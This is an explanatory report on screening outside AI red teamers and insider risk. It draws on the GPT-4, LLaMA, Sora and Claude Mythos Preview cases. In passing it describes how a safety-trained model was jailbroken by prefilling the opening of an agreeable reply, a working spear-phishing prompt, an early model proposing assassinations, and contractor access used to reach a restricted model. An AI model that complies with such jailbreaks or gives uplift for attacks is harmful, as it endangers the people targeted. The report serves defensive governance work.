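# Screening AI red teamers for trustworthiness and managing insider risk

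## What testers can reach, what could go wrong, and what screening checks

AI developers let people outside the company test their models, often before the public can use them. A red teamer, or tester, attacks or probes an AI system with the developer's permission to find dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. The tester does roughly what a criminal would do, which makes the work both useful and risky. The tester may get hold of an unreleased model, a working method of attack, or instructions that could help someone cause serious harm. Screening, or vetting, means the checks a developer runs on testers before and during access. How much those checks can achieve depends on what the tester can reach and which harm the developer wants to avoid.

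### Who tests, and on which versions

OpenAI uses most kinds of outside tester. In an update on its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a Red Teaming Network of individual specialists, research institutions and civil society groups. It also worked with the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research, and ran public bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find and report flaws. Government institutes also test models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the user's behalf, and OpenAI says the same team later attacked the released system. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI),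 a defence and security think tank. Contractors are easier to overlook, because a developer hires them for some other job, such as preparing training data, and they gain access while doing it.

Testers want access to a model before release partly because if they find a dangerous ability afterwards, the public already has it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that the commercial product is a poor guide to what a model can do. Its guardrails hide abilities, and its query limits can leave testers with too few trials for reliable statistics. A model that refuses a question about a pathogen may still know the answer, which matters because someone may later find a way past the safeguards. To find out what it knows, testers ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, or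 ask the developer to switch off the classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous prompts and answers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, points out that testers who attack a model's safeguards need those safeguards switched on. A developer can therefore keep the version with safeguards removed for the smaller group who measure what the model can do without them. The Forum expects outside assessors to give firmer security guarantees when they receive models with fewer protections.

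Some outside testers get access to a model well before it is finished. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says that assessors received early checkpoints of its o3 model (snapshots from development) as well as the launch candidates. Access is often brief. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Such a short period limits what testers can find and leaves little time to vet new ones, which probably favours people the developer has approved before.

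### Three levels of access

Hurel and colleagues sort access into three levels, a scheme they take from Charnock and colleagues.

At AL1, or black-box access, the tester sends prompts, sees outputs, and gets only basic documentation. A chemist who types questions about nerve agents into an unreleased model and reads the answers has AL1.

AL2, or grey-box access, gives testers partial access to the model's internals. They might see log-probabilities, the scores a model gives to each possible next fragment of text, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data they choose. For example, a tester could fine-tune it on a small set of harmful questions and answers to see whether it stops refusing harmful requests.

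AL3, or white-box access, covers everything: the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the architecture, the training data and the activations (the values that pass through the network as it works). An evaluator at this level can look for internal signs that a model represents a statement as false while asserting it. Charnock and colleagues describe how a developer can give this access without handing over files, either through an interface to a model that stays on the developer's servers or by hosting the evaluation on its premises.

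The access levels roughly track the risk that a tester will steal the model, but not the risk that a tester will misuse it. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, a helpful-only model and the power to switch off the classifiers both count as black-box access, the lowest level. A tester at that level cannot copy the weights, but may be using a system that will answer almost anything.

### Three harms, and whether anyone can undo them

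The most serious leak is of the model itself. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and no one can recall the copies, as Meta found with its LLaMA model in 2023. A thief can also use distillation, asking the model a great many questions and training a second model on the answers. No one can recall that second model either. A leak of access alone is less serious. When outsiders get in with someone else's login, as in the unauthorised use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor in April 2026, the developer can close the account, but the intruders keep whatever they have already taken.

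Testers also produce material worth stealing, including jailbreaks and dangerous model outputs. A jailbreak is an input that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training, and a universal jailbreak is one prompt or method that defeats the safeguards across many forbidden questions. If a tester posts one online, the developer can usually fix the problem by retraining the model or adding a filter. Until then the method works for everyone, and the fix does not reach copies of the model that people have already downloaded. The developer cannot undo the leak of a dangerous output, such as a transcript in which a model without safeguards explains how to make a pathogen more transmissible. Such a transcript is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Charnock and colleagues warn that full evaluation transcripts may contain such material, and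 suggest that developers redact what the evaluation does not need and send the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security.

A tester can do harm without leaking anything. Uplift is the added ability to do harm that a person gains from an AI system, compared with other sources. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, describes human uplift studies as testing whether people do a task better with AI than with the status quo, such as an internet search. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack. The developer cannot take back what that person learned, and may not even notice the misuse, because testers are supposed to ask dangerous questions and a malicious tester's log looks much like any other.

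Screening matters most where a tester could misuse what the model reveals, because technical defences against theft do little to prevent this. An enclave can stop a tester from copying weights, but the tester can still read the model's answers. Checking testers for expertise also selects some people who could do harm. For example, a developer wants a virologist to judge whether a model's virology is dangerous, but a virologist is better placed than most people to act on a dangerous answer.

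### Malice, carelessness and stolen credentials

Security agencies treat outside testers as insiders. The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) defines an insider as any person who has, or previously had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. It defines insider risk as the likelihood of harm or loss "because of the action or inaction of an insider", together with its impact. Until May 2023, NPSA counted people as insiders only if they exploited their access or intended to. It dropped that condition because its research showed that people with legitimate access also cause harm unintentionally. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), expressly lists contractors and vendors as insiders.

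Most people think of insider risk as malice, such as a tester who joins in order to steal or who sells a jailbreak after a quarrel over pay. CISA also describes collusion, in which outside criminals recruit an insider. Background checks are meant to catch malicious insiders, but they catch only some of them, because a check at hiring cannot detect an intention that forms later. NPSA's *Personnel Security* (2015) describes insider acts by employees who had no malicious intent when they joined but whose loyalties later changed. It lists money, revenge, notoriety, ideology, fear and coercion among the motives, and cites employers' weak grievance procedures and poor management as contributing factors.

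Trustworthy people can also cause harm through carelessness. CISA distinguishes negligent insiders, who know the rules and ignore them, from accidental ones, who might, for example, send a file to the wrong address. OpenAI reported that in 2026 Irregular, a cybersecurity testing firm, was running hacking exercises that it meant to isolate from the internet, but an error in setting up the test environment let the models reach the public internet. A criminal record check would not have prevented that error, but training and having a second person review the configuration might have.

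Someone who uses stolen credentials to do harm has not been through screening. Hurel and colleagues cite thieves who in 2025 took valid login tokens belonging to a chatbot from the software company Salesloft and used them to extract large volumes of data from its customers' accounts. Vetting an account's legitimate holder does little to prevent this, though a careful person may be harder to trick. Hardware keys and logins that expire address the risk directly.

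### What each check asks

"Screening" can mean checks for quite different things, and a developer that runs one of them may mistakenly believe it has covered the others.

| Check | The question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | Is the applicant the person they claim to be? | What they intend, and who else may use the account |
| Criminal and employment record | Is there a relevant conviction or dismissal, and did they hold the jobs they list? | Anyone whose first offence lies ahead |
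| Expertise and affiliation | Can they do the work, and does a known institution stand behind them? | Whether they will use the skill for testing only |
| Conflicts of interest | Does a financial, professional or personal tie give them reason to bias findings or misuse access? | Ties that they do not declare |
| Security clearance | Does a government trust them with classified information? | Capable people who have never sought or could not get one |
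| Continued monitoring | Has their conduct or situation changed, and are they keeping to the agreed task? | What they remember and use elsewhere |

Identity verification is the cheapest of these checks and the easiest to overrate. It gives a developer someone to hold responsible after a leak, which may deter a person with a career to lose, but it doesn't reveal a tester's intentions. Conflicts of interest can matter even when everyone is honest. Charnock and colleagues observe that an evaluator who works for several AI companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few people combine skill at drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity, so requiring that expertise leaves a small pool of candidates before any other condition is applied.

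Unlike the rest, continued monitoring starts after admission. NPSA's *Insider Risk Guidance* lists employment screening and ongoing personnel security as separate subjects. For a red teamer, monitoring would mean reviewing session logs, asking again about new employers or funders, and ending access when the task ends.

Some checks apply to an organisation as a whole. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show "security readiness" before they receive privileged access, meaning strict rules for handling data, confidentiality agreements and controls on who can see what. Meeting that standard does not show that everyone at a firm is trustworthy, and a trustworthy independent researcher may struggle to meet it without a security department.

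### The RUSI ratings and the place of screening among the controls

Hurel and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt so far to match kinds of access with risks. They consulted 39 experts through individual consultations and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. The workshops included evaluators, red teamers, security specialists and people from AI companies. Participants and other specialists commented on drafts early in 2026. Google, whose own models are among those at issue, supported the project, though the paper carries a disclaimer that the views in it are not necessarily Google's. The paper covers only closed models and leaves out access by regulators and law enforcement.

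They name seven categories of risk: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer built it, manipulation of the model, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, compromised credentials, and access that outlasts its purpose. They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real-world harm, separately as a possible outcome. They then rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. HIGH means the access is a primary mechanism, without which the attack would be much harder. MED means it helps meaningfully, and LOW means its contribution is indirect or limited. Part of the matrix follows.

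| Kind of access | Model theft | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs (AL1–AL2) | MED | HIGH | MED | LOW |
| Reading the model's internals (AL2–AL3) | HIGH | MED | MED | HIGH |
| Changing the model's internals (AL2–AL3) | MED | HIGH | HIGH | MED |
| Seeing evaluation data and results (AL1–AL2) | no rating | MED | LOW | HIGH |

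Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals carries the highest risk overall, and prompting and evaluation data the lowest. The HIGH rating for jailbreaks in the top row is almost self-evident, since many red teamers are there to find jailbreaks by prompting. The lack of a row for helpful-only models is more troubling, because the MED rating for weaponisation covers all prompting, and a model that never refuses would presumably deserve a higher one.

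The accompanying table of controls mentions personnel checks only twice. "Security screening of personnel" is listed under model theft, alongside session logging, access limits and rules for storing transcripts. "Third-party vetting" is listed under weaponisation, next to a proposal to give evaluators different tiers of access based on their clearance or the scope of the work. Developer and evaluator share responsibility for both, and neither entry specifies which checks to run. The table lists other controls for the remaining risks: disclosure agreements and time-limited access for jailbreaks; security training and secure environments for accidental exposure; and multifactor authentication and hardware keys for compromised credentials.

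That division makes sense for carelessness and stolen logins, which vetting does little to prevent, but less sense for malice. Hurel and colleagues name insiders among the main threat actors for capability reconstruction and model manipulation. Yet they do not list personnel screening among the controls for capability reconstruction, and the table has no row for manipulation, although they consider changing a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access. They do say their list of controls is not exhaustive.

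The ratings are expert judgements about what each kind of access makes possible. They don't estimate how often testers abuse that access or how many abuses screening would stop. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and open to reclassification, and concede that some of the threats are hypothetical. Better estimates would need better records, but there is no comprehensive system for publicly reporting such incidents. The paper's examples show how thin the record is. Each of the eight headings, the seven risks and weaponisation, has a main real-life example, and most of these involve ordinary customers, criminals, an employee or another industry's software. Only two involve outsiders to whom an AI developer had given access: the researchers who received LLaMA, and an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of guidance on training data open to anyone, though there is no evidence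 that anybody misused it.

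## Early disputes and leaks among testers of GPT-4, LLaMA and Sora

Three early episodes add to that thin record. In 2022 OpenAI dropped a GPT-4 tester who had taken his safety concerns to a board member. In 2023 someone put the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, days after Meta announced that researchers could have them. In 2024 a group of artists let the public use Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, through their own test access. The GPT-4 tester and the artists have explained their reasons at length, but whoever leaked LLaMA never has.

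### GPT-4: a tester goes to the board

By his own account, Nathan Labenz needed only a record as a helpful customer and an expression of interest to join the GPT-4 red team. His company, Waymark, makes video advertisements with AI and paid OpenAI a couple of thousand dollars a month for a plan that included an account manager. In *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, a 2023 episode of his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, he says that Waymark had become a good source of feedback and that OpenAI let it preview a new model, later named GPT-4, in late August 2022. Labenz thought the staff underestimated what they had built. He asked whether he could join a safety review, and they invited him to the red team's Slack channel.

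OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts to test GPT-4. In the system card, the document on the model's risks and testing, OpenAI wrote that it chose them for their research or experience in particular areas of risk. It conceded that this favoured highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for the Financial Times report *OpenAI's red team*. They had each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work, and most had earned about $100 an hour. Labenz took no pay and, by his own estimate, worked 80 hours a week for two months.

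Labenz's essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023), published just after the board briefly removed OpenAI's chief executive, describes a weak programme for testing GPT-4. He counted about 30 participants, half of them active, and says they got little guidance. The first version of the model had not been trained to refuse requests. When he played an anti-AI radical, it proposed assassinating leading figures in the field and gave names. OpenAI then supplied a "safety" version that it expected to refuse dangerous requests. Labenz told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that this version refused to explain how to kill as many people as possible, but complied once he added the opening words of an agreeable reply. Staff told him they couldn't reproduce the failure, so he offered them screenshots.

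He asked whether OpenAI had set conditions for releasing the model and how it would control the next one. The staff said they couldn't tell him. He said he felt he had to tell someone else, and he recalls the answer as "You got to do what you got to do." He then described the unreleased model to several friends in AI safety, who put him in touch with a member of OpenAI's board. The board member had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, and promised to look into his concerns.

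Meanwhile another red teamer, whom Labenz had consulted, told OpenAI what Labenz was doing. Labenz guesses that this person feared news of such a powerful model would speed up a race to build others. OpenAI's staff called Labenz to a video meeting, said it was not appropriate for him to talk to people outside, and ended his part in the project. The board member wrote that the team had accused Labenz of "indiscretions" and that the board member would now take the matter up internally.

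Labenz is the only source for most of this. Murgia lists him among the red teamers she interviewed, so he did take part, but nobody else has publicly confirmed the conversations with staff, the board meeting, the call or the note. He leaves everyone else anonymous, and he told 80,000 Hours that his memory of the board meeting may have changed with retelling. OpenAI does not appear to have answered his account in public. Sherwood News interviewed him and other testers for *The crash test dummies for new AI models* and asked OpenAI for comment, but got no response. Many of the testers Murgia interviewed considered OpenAI's assessment rigorous, and those working on security said the model's answers became considerably safer over time. Their view is compatible with Labenz's account, since he saw only a few early versions, and he later decided that he had seen OpenAI at an unrepresentative moment.

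OpenAI still had a reasonable complaint against Labenz. While rumours about GPT-4 were spreading, he gave several outsiders a detailed summary of what it could do. He also got round OpenAI's instruction not to run benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, by entering the questions by hand. A developer can't easily rely on a tester who decides for himself which instructions matter. But he had warned the staff before he went to anyone else, and the person he eventually told sat on the board that governed the company.

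We learn more about the risk he posed from what he did after his removal. He considered going to the press or a member of Congress, but decided to wait. Weeks later, ChatGPT came out with a weaker model and better safeguards, which reassured him. He still had a prompt that made GPT-4 carry out spear phishing, a fraud that tricks a chosen person into giving up private information. The prompt worked on successive versions for about a year, and he reported it to OpenAI after each update. He did not describe it publicly until November 2023, when the newest model had begun to refuse it, and he withheld a subtler version that still worked. A tester with a grudge could have posted the original on the day OpenAI removed him.

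### LLaMA: weights for approved researchers

Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, in February 2023. Google and OpenAI kept their comparable models on their own servers, but Meta let approved researchers download LLaMA, including its weights, to study faults such as bias and false statements. Researchers could request it through Meta's GitHub page, according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a network whose users share files directly with one another, so there was no central copy to delete.

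OODA Loop says a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, leaked LLaMA in late February, while VentureBeat dates the leak to March. No one seems to have publicly identified the user, who could have been an approved researcher, a colleague with access to the same files, or a stranger who had obtained a copy from either. Without knowing who it was, nobody can tell whether Meta approved someone untrustworthy or a trustworthy researcher was careless with the files.

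In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what safeguards it had against LLaMA's spread (US Senate, 2023). Hawley's office commented in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023) that the vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal". The senators were inferring this from the outcome, since they were still asking Meta how it had vetted the researchers. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat beyond reaffirming Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI". Meta does not appear to have published answers to the senators' questions.

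The senators put "leak" in quotation marks because they doubted it was the right word. They pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success, and argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread. If they were right, Meta may never have expected its approval process to contain the model. The harm they could document by then was modest. LLaMA would write a message in which a fraudster posed as someone's son and asked for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. People had also used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder.

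A leak would have been hard to prevent even with serious vetting, because a single leaker was enough. Suppose a developer sends weights to 1,000 people and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Vetting that halved each person's risk would lower this only to about 39 per cent, while sending the weights to just ten people, with no better vetting, would lower it to about 1 per cent. The number of recipients can therefore matter more than the quality of the checks, though these numbers are invented and Meta has not said how many people it approved.

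### Sora: three hours of public access

OpenAI gave about 300 artists free, unlimited use of Sora before its release. The artists say that it promised to make them "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". OpenAI told The Decoder that participation was voluntary, that nobody had to give feedback, and that artists only had to use the tool responsibly and keep confidential details to themselves (*Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work*, 2024). The artists say that OpenAI also had to approve every video before they shared it.

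On 26 November 2024 a group called PR Puppets put up a page that let anyone make videos with Sora. The page was on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The Decoder reported that Tibor Blaho, a developer who examined the code, found that the page connected directly to OpenAI's servers with fixed login data, so visitors needed no accounts of their own. The group had not obtained the model itself. After about three hours OpenAI closed early access for everyone in the programme. Elwes (2024), one of the organisers, wrote in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* that visitors had made 217 videos by then.

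In *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, the open letter that accompanied the page, Elwes, Akten and colleagues objected that hundreds of artists were testing the product unpaid for a company worth $150 billion. A few would win a screening of their films, which the group thought trivial compared with the marketing value to OpenAI. They accused OpenAI of "art washing", meaning using artists to persuade the public that Sora was good for art. More than a dozen artists signed the letter, but C21Media reported that nobody knew how many testers had taken part in the leak or supported it. Data Phoenix counted at least two members of the programme in the group.

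OpenAI's spokesperson replied that hundreds of artists had shaped Sora's development and helped the company decide which features and safeguards to build first. The spokesperson told Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, that the company was "excited to offer these artists free access" and would keep supporting them through grants and events. The company did not discuss the approval rule in the statements reporters quoted. OpenAI released Sora to the public about two weeks later.

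### What the developers could take back

OpenAI could end the Sora leak because the model had never left its servers, whereas Meta had no equivalent option once people had copied LLaMA's weights. On the day of the Sora leak, Goldman called it much less devastating than a leak of the code and weights would have been. The best-supported lesson of the three episodes is that developers keep more control when outsiders use a model on the developer's servers than when they receive its weights, whatever the testers' motives.

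Even so, OpenAI could not retrieve the videos that people had already shared online. Labenz lost his access to GPT-4 but kept his prompts, and he tried them all on ChatGPT the day it came out. Revoking access can also hurt testers who were not involved, since OpenAI suspended all of the roughly 300 artists to stop a few. The company also has to notice the problem before it can act. The Sora group announced itself with an open letter and a public web page, and the leak still lasted three hours. A tester who quietly shared a login with one friend might have gone unnoticed for months.

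The senators asked Meta whether it had considered offering LLaMA through its own servers or in a restricted environment. They also acknowledged that this would make some research harder than it is with the full model. White-box access on the developer's own servers now allows some of that research, but it suits a few evaluators with specific questions better than hundreds of academics who want to experiment freely. A developer that wants broad research therefore still faces a choice similar to Meta's.

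### Conscience, grievance and background checks

Labenz says he acted from conscience, and the Sora group says it acted from grievance. A background check would probably not have flagged either, because neither account contains anything that a search of criminal or employment records was likely to find. Labenz and the named artists had public careers, so they would have passed identity checks too.

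A more intrusive check, such as reading applicants' past writing, might have let OpenAI exclude anyone who had joined artists' long-running complaints about AI companies' use of their work. But OpenAI seems to have already chosen artists who were sympathetic to AI. The PR Puppets wrote that they were not against AI as an artistic tool, and that if they had been, "we probably wouldn't have been invited to this program". Their anger was at least partly about how OpenAI ran the programme, which they could learn only by joining. Their motive therefore developed at least partly after admission, as in the insider cases that NPSA describes.

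Screening might have flagged the same traits that made Labenz suited to the work. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had spent 15 years reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could destroy humanity. A reviewer looking for people likely to raise an alarm might have rejected him for that, and OpenAI would have lost a tester who, by his own account, wrote about half the posts in the red team's channel for a while. A conflict-of-interest check would have shown that Waymark depended on OpenAI, but Labenz says he kept his story to himself for a year partly because he feared damaging that relationship.

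Labenz told the staff that he was going to take his worries to someone else, and this was the best predictor of what he would do. No background check could have given them that information, and they had it in time to offer him a person to talk to.

A channel for concerns would probably have helped more in Labenz's case than any vetting. He took his concerns outside OpenAI only after the red team's staff refused to answer him, and he needed friends to introduce him to the board. If testers could have directly approached someone with authority over safety, the matter might have stayed inside the company. This is a guess based on Labenz's account alone, and he might have found that person's answers inadequate too. He says OpenAI later accepted part of his criticism. He had written to the company that keeping testers uninformed would radicalise some of them, and it replied that it had learned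 from the first round and would do some things differently.

Secrecy makes the lack of such a channel worse. OpenAI tells members of its Red Teaming Network that their projects often fall under non-disclosure agreements or stay confidential indefinitely, and it asks for similar agreements in its biology bounties. These terms are a sensible way to protect dangerous findings, but a tester who is bound by them and has nobody inside the company to raise concerns with can only stay silent or break the agreement.

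OpenAI could have treated the Sora group fairly at little cost. It pays members of its Red Teaming Network for their projects. Paying 300 artists at the rate GPT-4 testers reported, for the same 10 to 40 hours each, would have cost between $300,000 and $1.2 million. Dropping the approval rule, or applying it only to videos that raised a safety problem, would have removed another grievance.

Paying the artists for testing might have reduced support for the protest, but one or two people with working logins would still have been enough for a leak of this kind. In his later statement, Elwes also gave a reason that payment would not have addressed. He asked why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off limits for artists if theirs was not off limits for OpenAI. Neither the letter nor his statement mentions an attempt to settle the dispute with OpenAI first, so the episode is little help in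 judging whether a complaints procedure would have worked. The threat of expulsion did not prevent the leak, and Elwes writes that the group knowingly gave up its access to Sora and to any future OpenAI programme.

Labenz wants the government to bar developers from cutting off red teamers for reporting concerns. Such a rule would have to specify who may receive a report, for example a board member or a regulator. Otherwise, a tester with a grudge could publish a login or a working jailbreak and claim the rule's protection. With those limits, the rule would have covered Labenz's meeting with the board member, though perhaps not his earlier conversations with friends. It would not have protected the PR Puppets for opening Sora to the public.

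## Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor, April 2026

In April 2026, people whom Anthropic had never invited reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too dangerous to release. One of them had access to Anthropic's models through work for one of its contractors. The others have no reported connection to Anthropic. OpenAI, by contrast, had chosen the artists who opened Sora to the public. A developer that relies on contractors to pick suitable people may know little about those people or their friends, as this case shows.

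### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, eleven partners joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and around 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. UNN's *Anthropic's potentially "dangerous" AI model Mythos accessed without permission* reports that Amazon sold access through its Bedrock platform to a limited list of approved organisations.

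Anthropic kept the model from the public because it was so good at hacking. The company said Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in tests, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written working code to exploit them. Engineers with no formal security training set it to work overnight and had complete exploits in the morning. Hart (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, remarks that Anthropic habitually uses alarming language. But outsiders also found the model capable. Mozilla said it had used a preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*.

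A list of unpatched flaws is as useful to a criminal as to the company that has to fix them. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, which defenders would lose if attackers could use the model, even if the weights never left Anthropic's servers.

The company did not publish a full list of participants. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* points out that the US cybersecurity agency CISA was not among them. The National Security Agency and CAISI reportedly had access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

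### The Mercor breach and the Discord group

Information about Mythos had already leaked once before its launch. In March, Fortune revealed the model's existence after Anthropic left details of it in a publicly accessible database.

The second leak came from Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help train AI models, and whose clients reportedly include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to Breached.company's *Mythos Inside*, Mercor confirmed on 31 March that it was one of thousands of organisations affected by an attack on LiteLLM, open-source software that passes requests between AI models. An extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that TechCrunch examined a sample, which included videos that appeared to show Mercor's workers talking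 to its AI systems, and material referring to Slack data. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and contractors filed five lawsuits over their personal data.

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. The forum was a channel on Discord, a chat service, whose members looked for information about unreleased models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces long extracts from the report, which describe how the group got in. The group guessed where the model was online from the format Anthropic used for other models, which the Mercor breach had revealed. One member also had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software, obtained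 from a company where they had done contract work evaluating the models.

The group said it wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. It had avoided giving Mythos hacking tasks and had asked it for things like simple websites, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Bloomberg's source also claimed the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

Bloomberg saw documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos that day, but it can't show that nobody had tried a hacking prompt in the previous two weeks. Readers have only one source's word for that, and the source asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. According to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026), TechCrunch understood Bloomberg's report to mean that the source was the contract worker, who would have had an obvious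 reason to present the group as harmless.

### Whose login, and which contractor

Later accounts differ on how the group used the worker's access. SiliconANGLE and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* both say the group used the member's credentials. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* calls the credentials "compromised", which suggests that attackers took them from an unwitting worker. The extracts from Bloomberg don't support this, as they describe a member of the group using access that came with a job.

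Even if Bloomberg's account is correct, it is unclear how the group used the worker's access. The worker may have shared a login, set up some kind of relay for the others, or typed in their requests. It is also unclear from the extracts whether the worker had permission to use Mythos. The fact that the group had to guess the model's location suggests that the worker had not been hired to evaluate it.

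Some accounts also confuse Mercor with the company that had given the worker access. Breached.company's full headline describes the group entering through Mercor's "backdoor", but Bloomberg traced only the naming format to Mercor and withheld the other company's name "for security reasons".

Anthropic confirmed much less. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company told the outlet on 22 April it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. Anthropic said it works with a small number of vendors to develop its models, and had so far found no breach outside the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems. These findings offer limited reassurance, because someone who reaches Mythos through a vendor's environment can make full use of the model without compromising any other Anthropic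 system.

As of late October 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have named the vendor, published the result of its investigation or announced any legal action. It also does not appear to have said when the group lost access, or whether it changed its rules for contractors as a result. In July it promised more rigorous checks on its testing partners' infrastructure (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*), but this followed failures in test environments involving the evaluation firm Irregular.

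### Screening passed down a chain

Anthropic approved the vendor, and the vendor took on the worker. The worker belonged to the Discord group, which neither company had reason to assess. In an arrangement like this, each party vets only the party it deals with directly. The developer can require its vendor to check staff, but it usually receives only an assurance that the vendor has done so. Neither company has said what checks this worker went through.

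The wider market for AI training work makes such checks harder. Futurism, drawing on New York Magazine's reporting, describes experts at Mercor who don't know whose model they are training and whose contracts often end without warning. A worker can't declare a conflict of interest with an unnamed client. A firm with constant turnover also has many accounts to open and close, and more chances to leave a former worker's account open.

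If the vendor had checked the worker's identity and criminal record, it would probably have found nothing. Anthropic told investors in October that people might seek jobs there under false identities or come under pressure to hand over data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Identity checks help against false identities, but no report suggests that the worker in the Mythos case used one or that anyone had pressured them.

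The useful fact for screening was that the worker belonged to a group that looked for unreleased models. A vendor could ask applicants about such ties, and a truthful answer would have justified at least a conversation. But the group's channel was private, and a reviewer searching under the worker's legal name might well have missed it. Excluding everyone with this hobby would also be a mistake, since the group reportedly used search tools that are common among cybersecurity researchers, and it is normal for people who test unreleased systems for a living to be curious about them. A vendor might do better to keep such people and tell them plainly that they will be fired if they look for models outside their assignment.

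That warning might not have been enough here. The worker feared reprisal, so presumably knew the group was doing something wrong, but still let Bloomberg watch a demonstration. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had acted as a challenge, much like a hacking contest where claiming unauthorised access counts as success. The announcement of a model too dangerous to release was a strong temptation for a group that seeks out secret models.

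### Measures that do not depend on the worker's character

If the worker had no assignment to test Mythos, the simplest remedy was to give each person access only to the models they were working on. The system would then have refused the group access despite its guess. Anthropic or the vendor would have had to keep a list of who needed each new model, which is tedious but much less work than investigating people's private lives. The source's claim about other unreleased models, if true, suggests that the worker's permissions were too broad in general.

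The effect of such a limit depends on which company enforces it. The Next Web argues that the group exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls. If a vendor's whole staff reaches the developer's models through one shared account, the developer sees a single customer and has to trust the vendor to separate its workers. Individual credentials would let the developer separate them itself. Nobody has reported how this vendor arranged its access.

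Device-bound credentials work only from a registered computer or with a physical key. They would have helped a great deal if a thief had stolen the worker's password, and they would have made casual sharing awkward. But they would not have stopped the worker from opening Mythos on an approved laptop and typing in whatever friends suggested. The measure therefore looks more valuable under PointGuard AI's account of events than under Bloomberg's.

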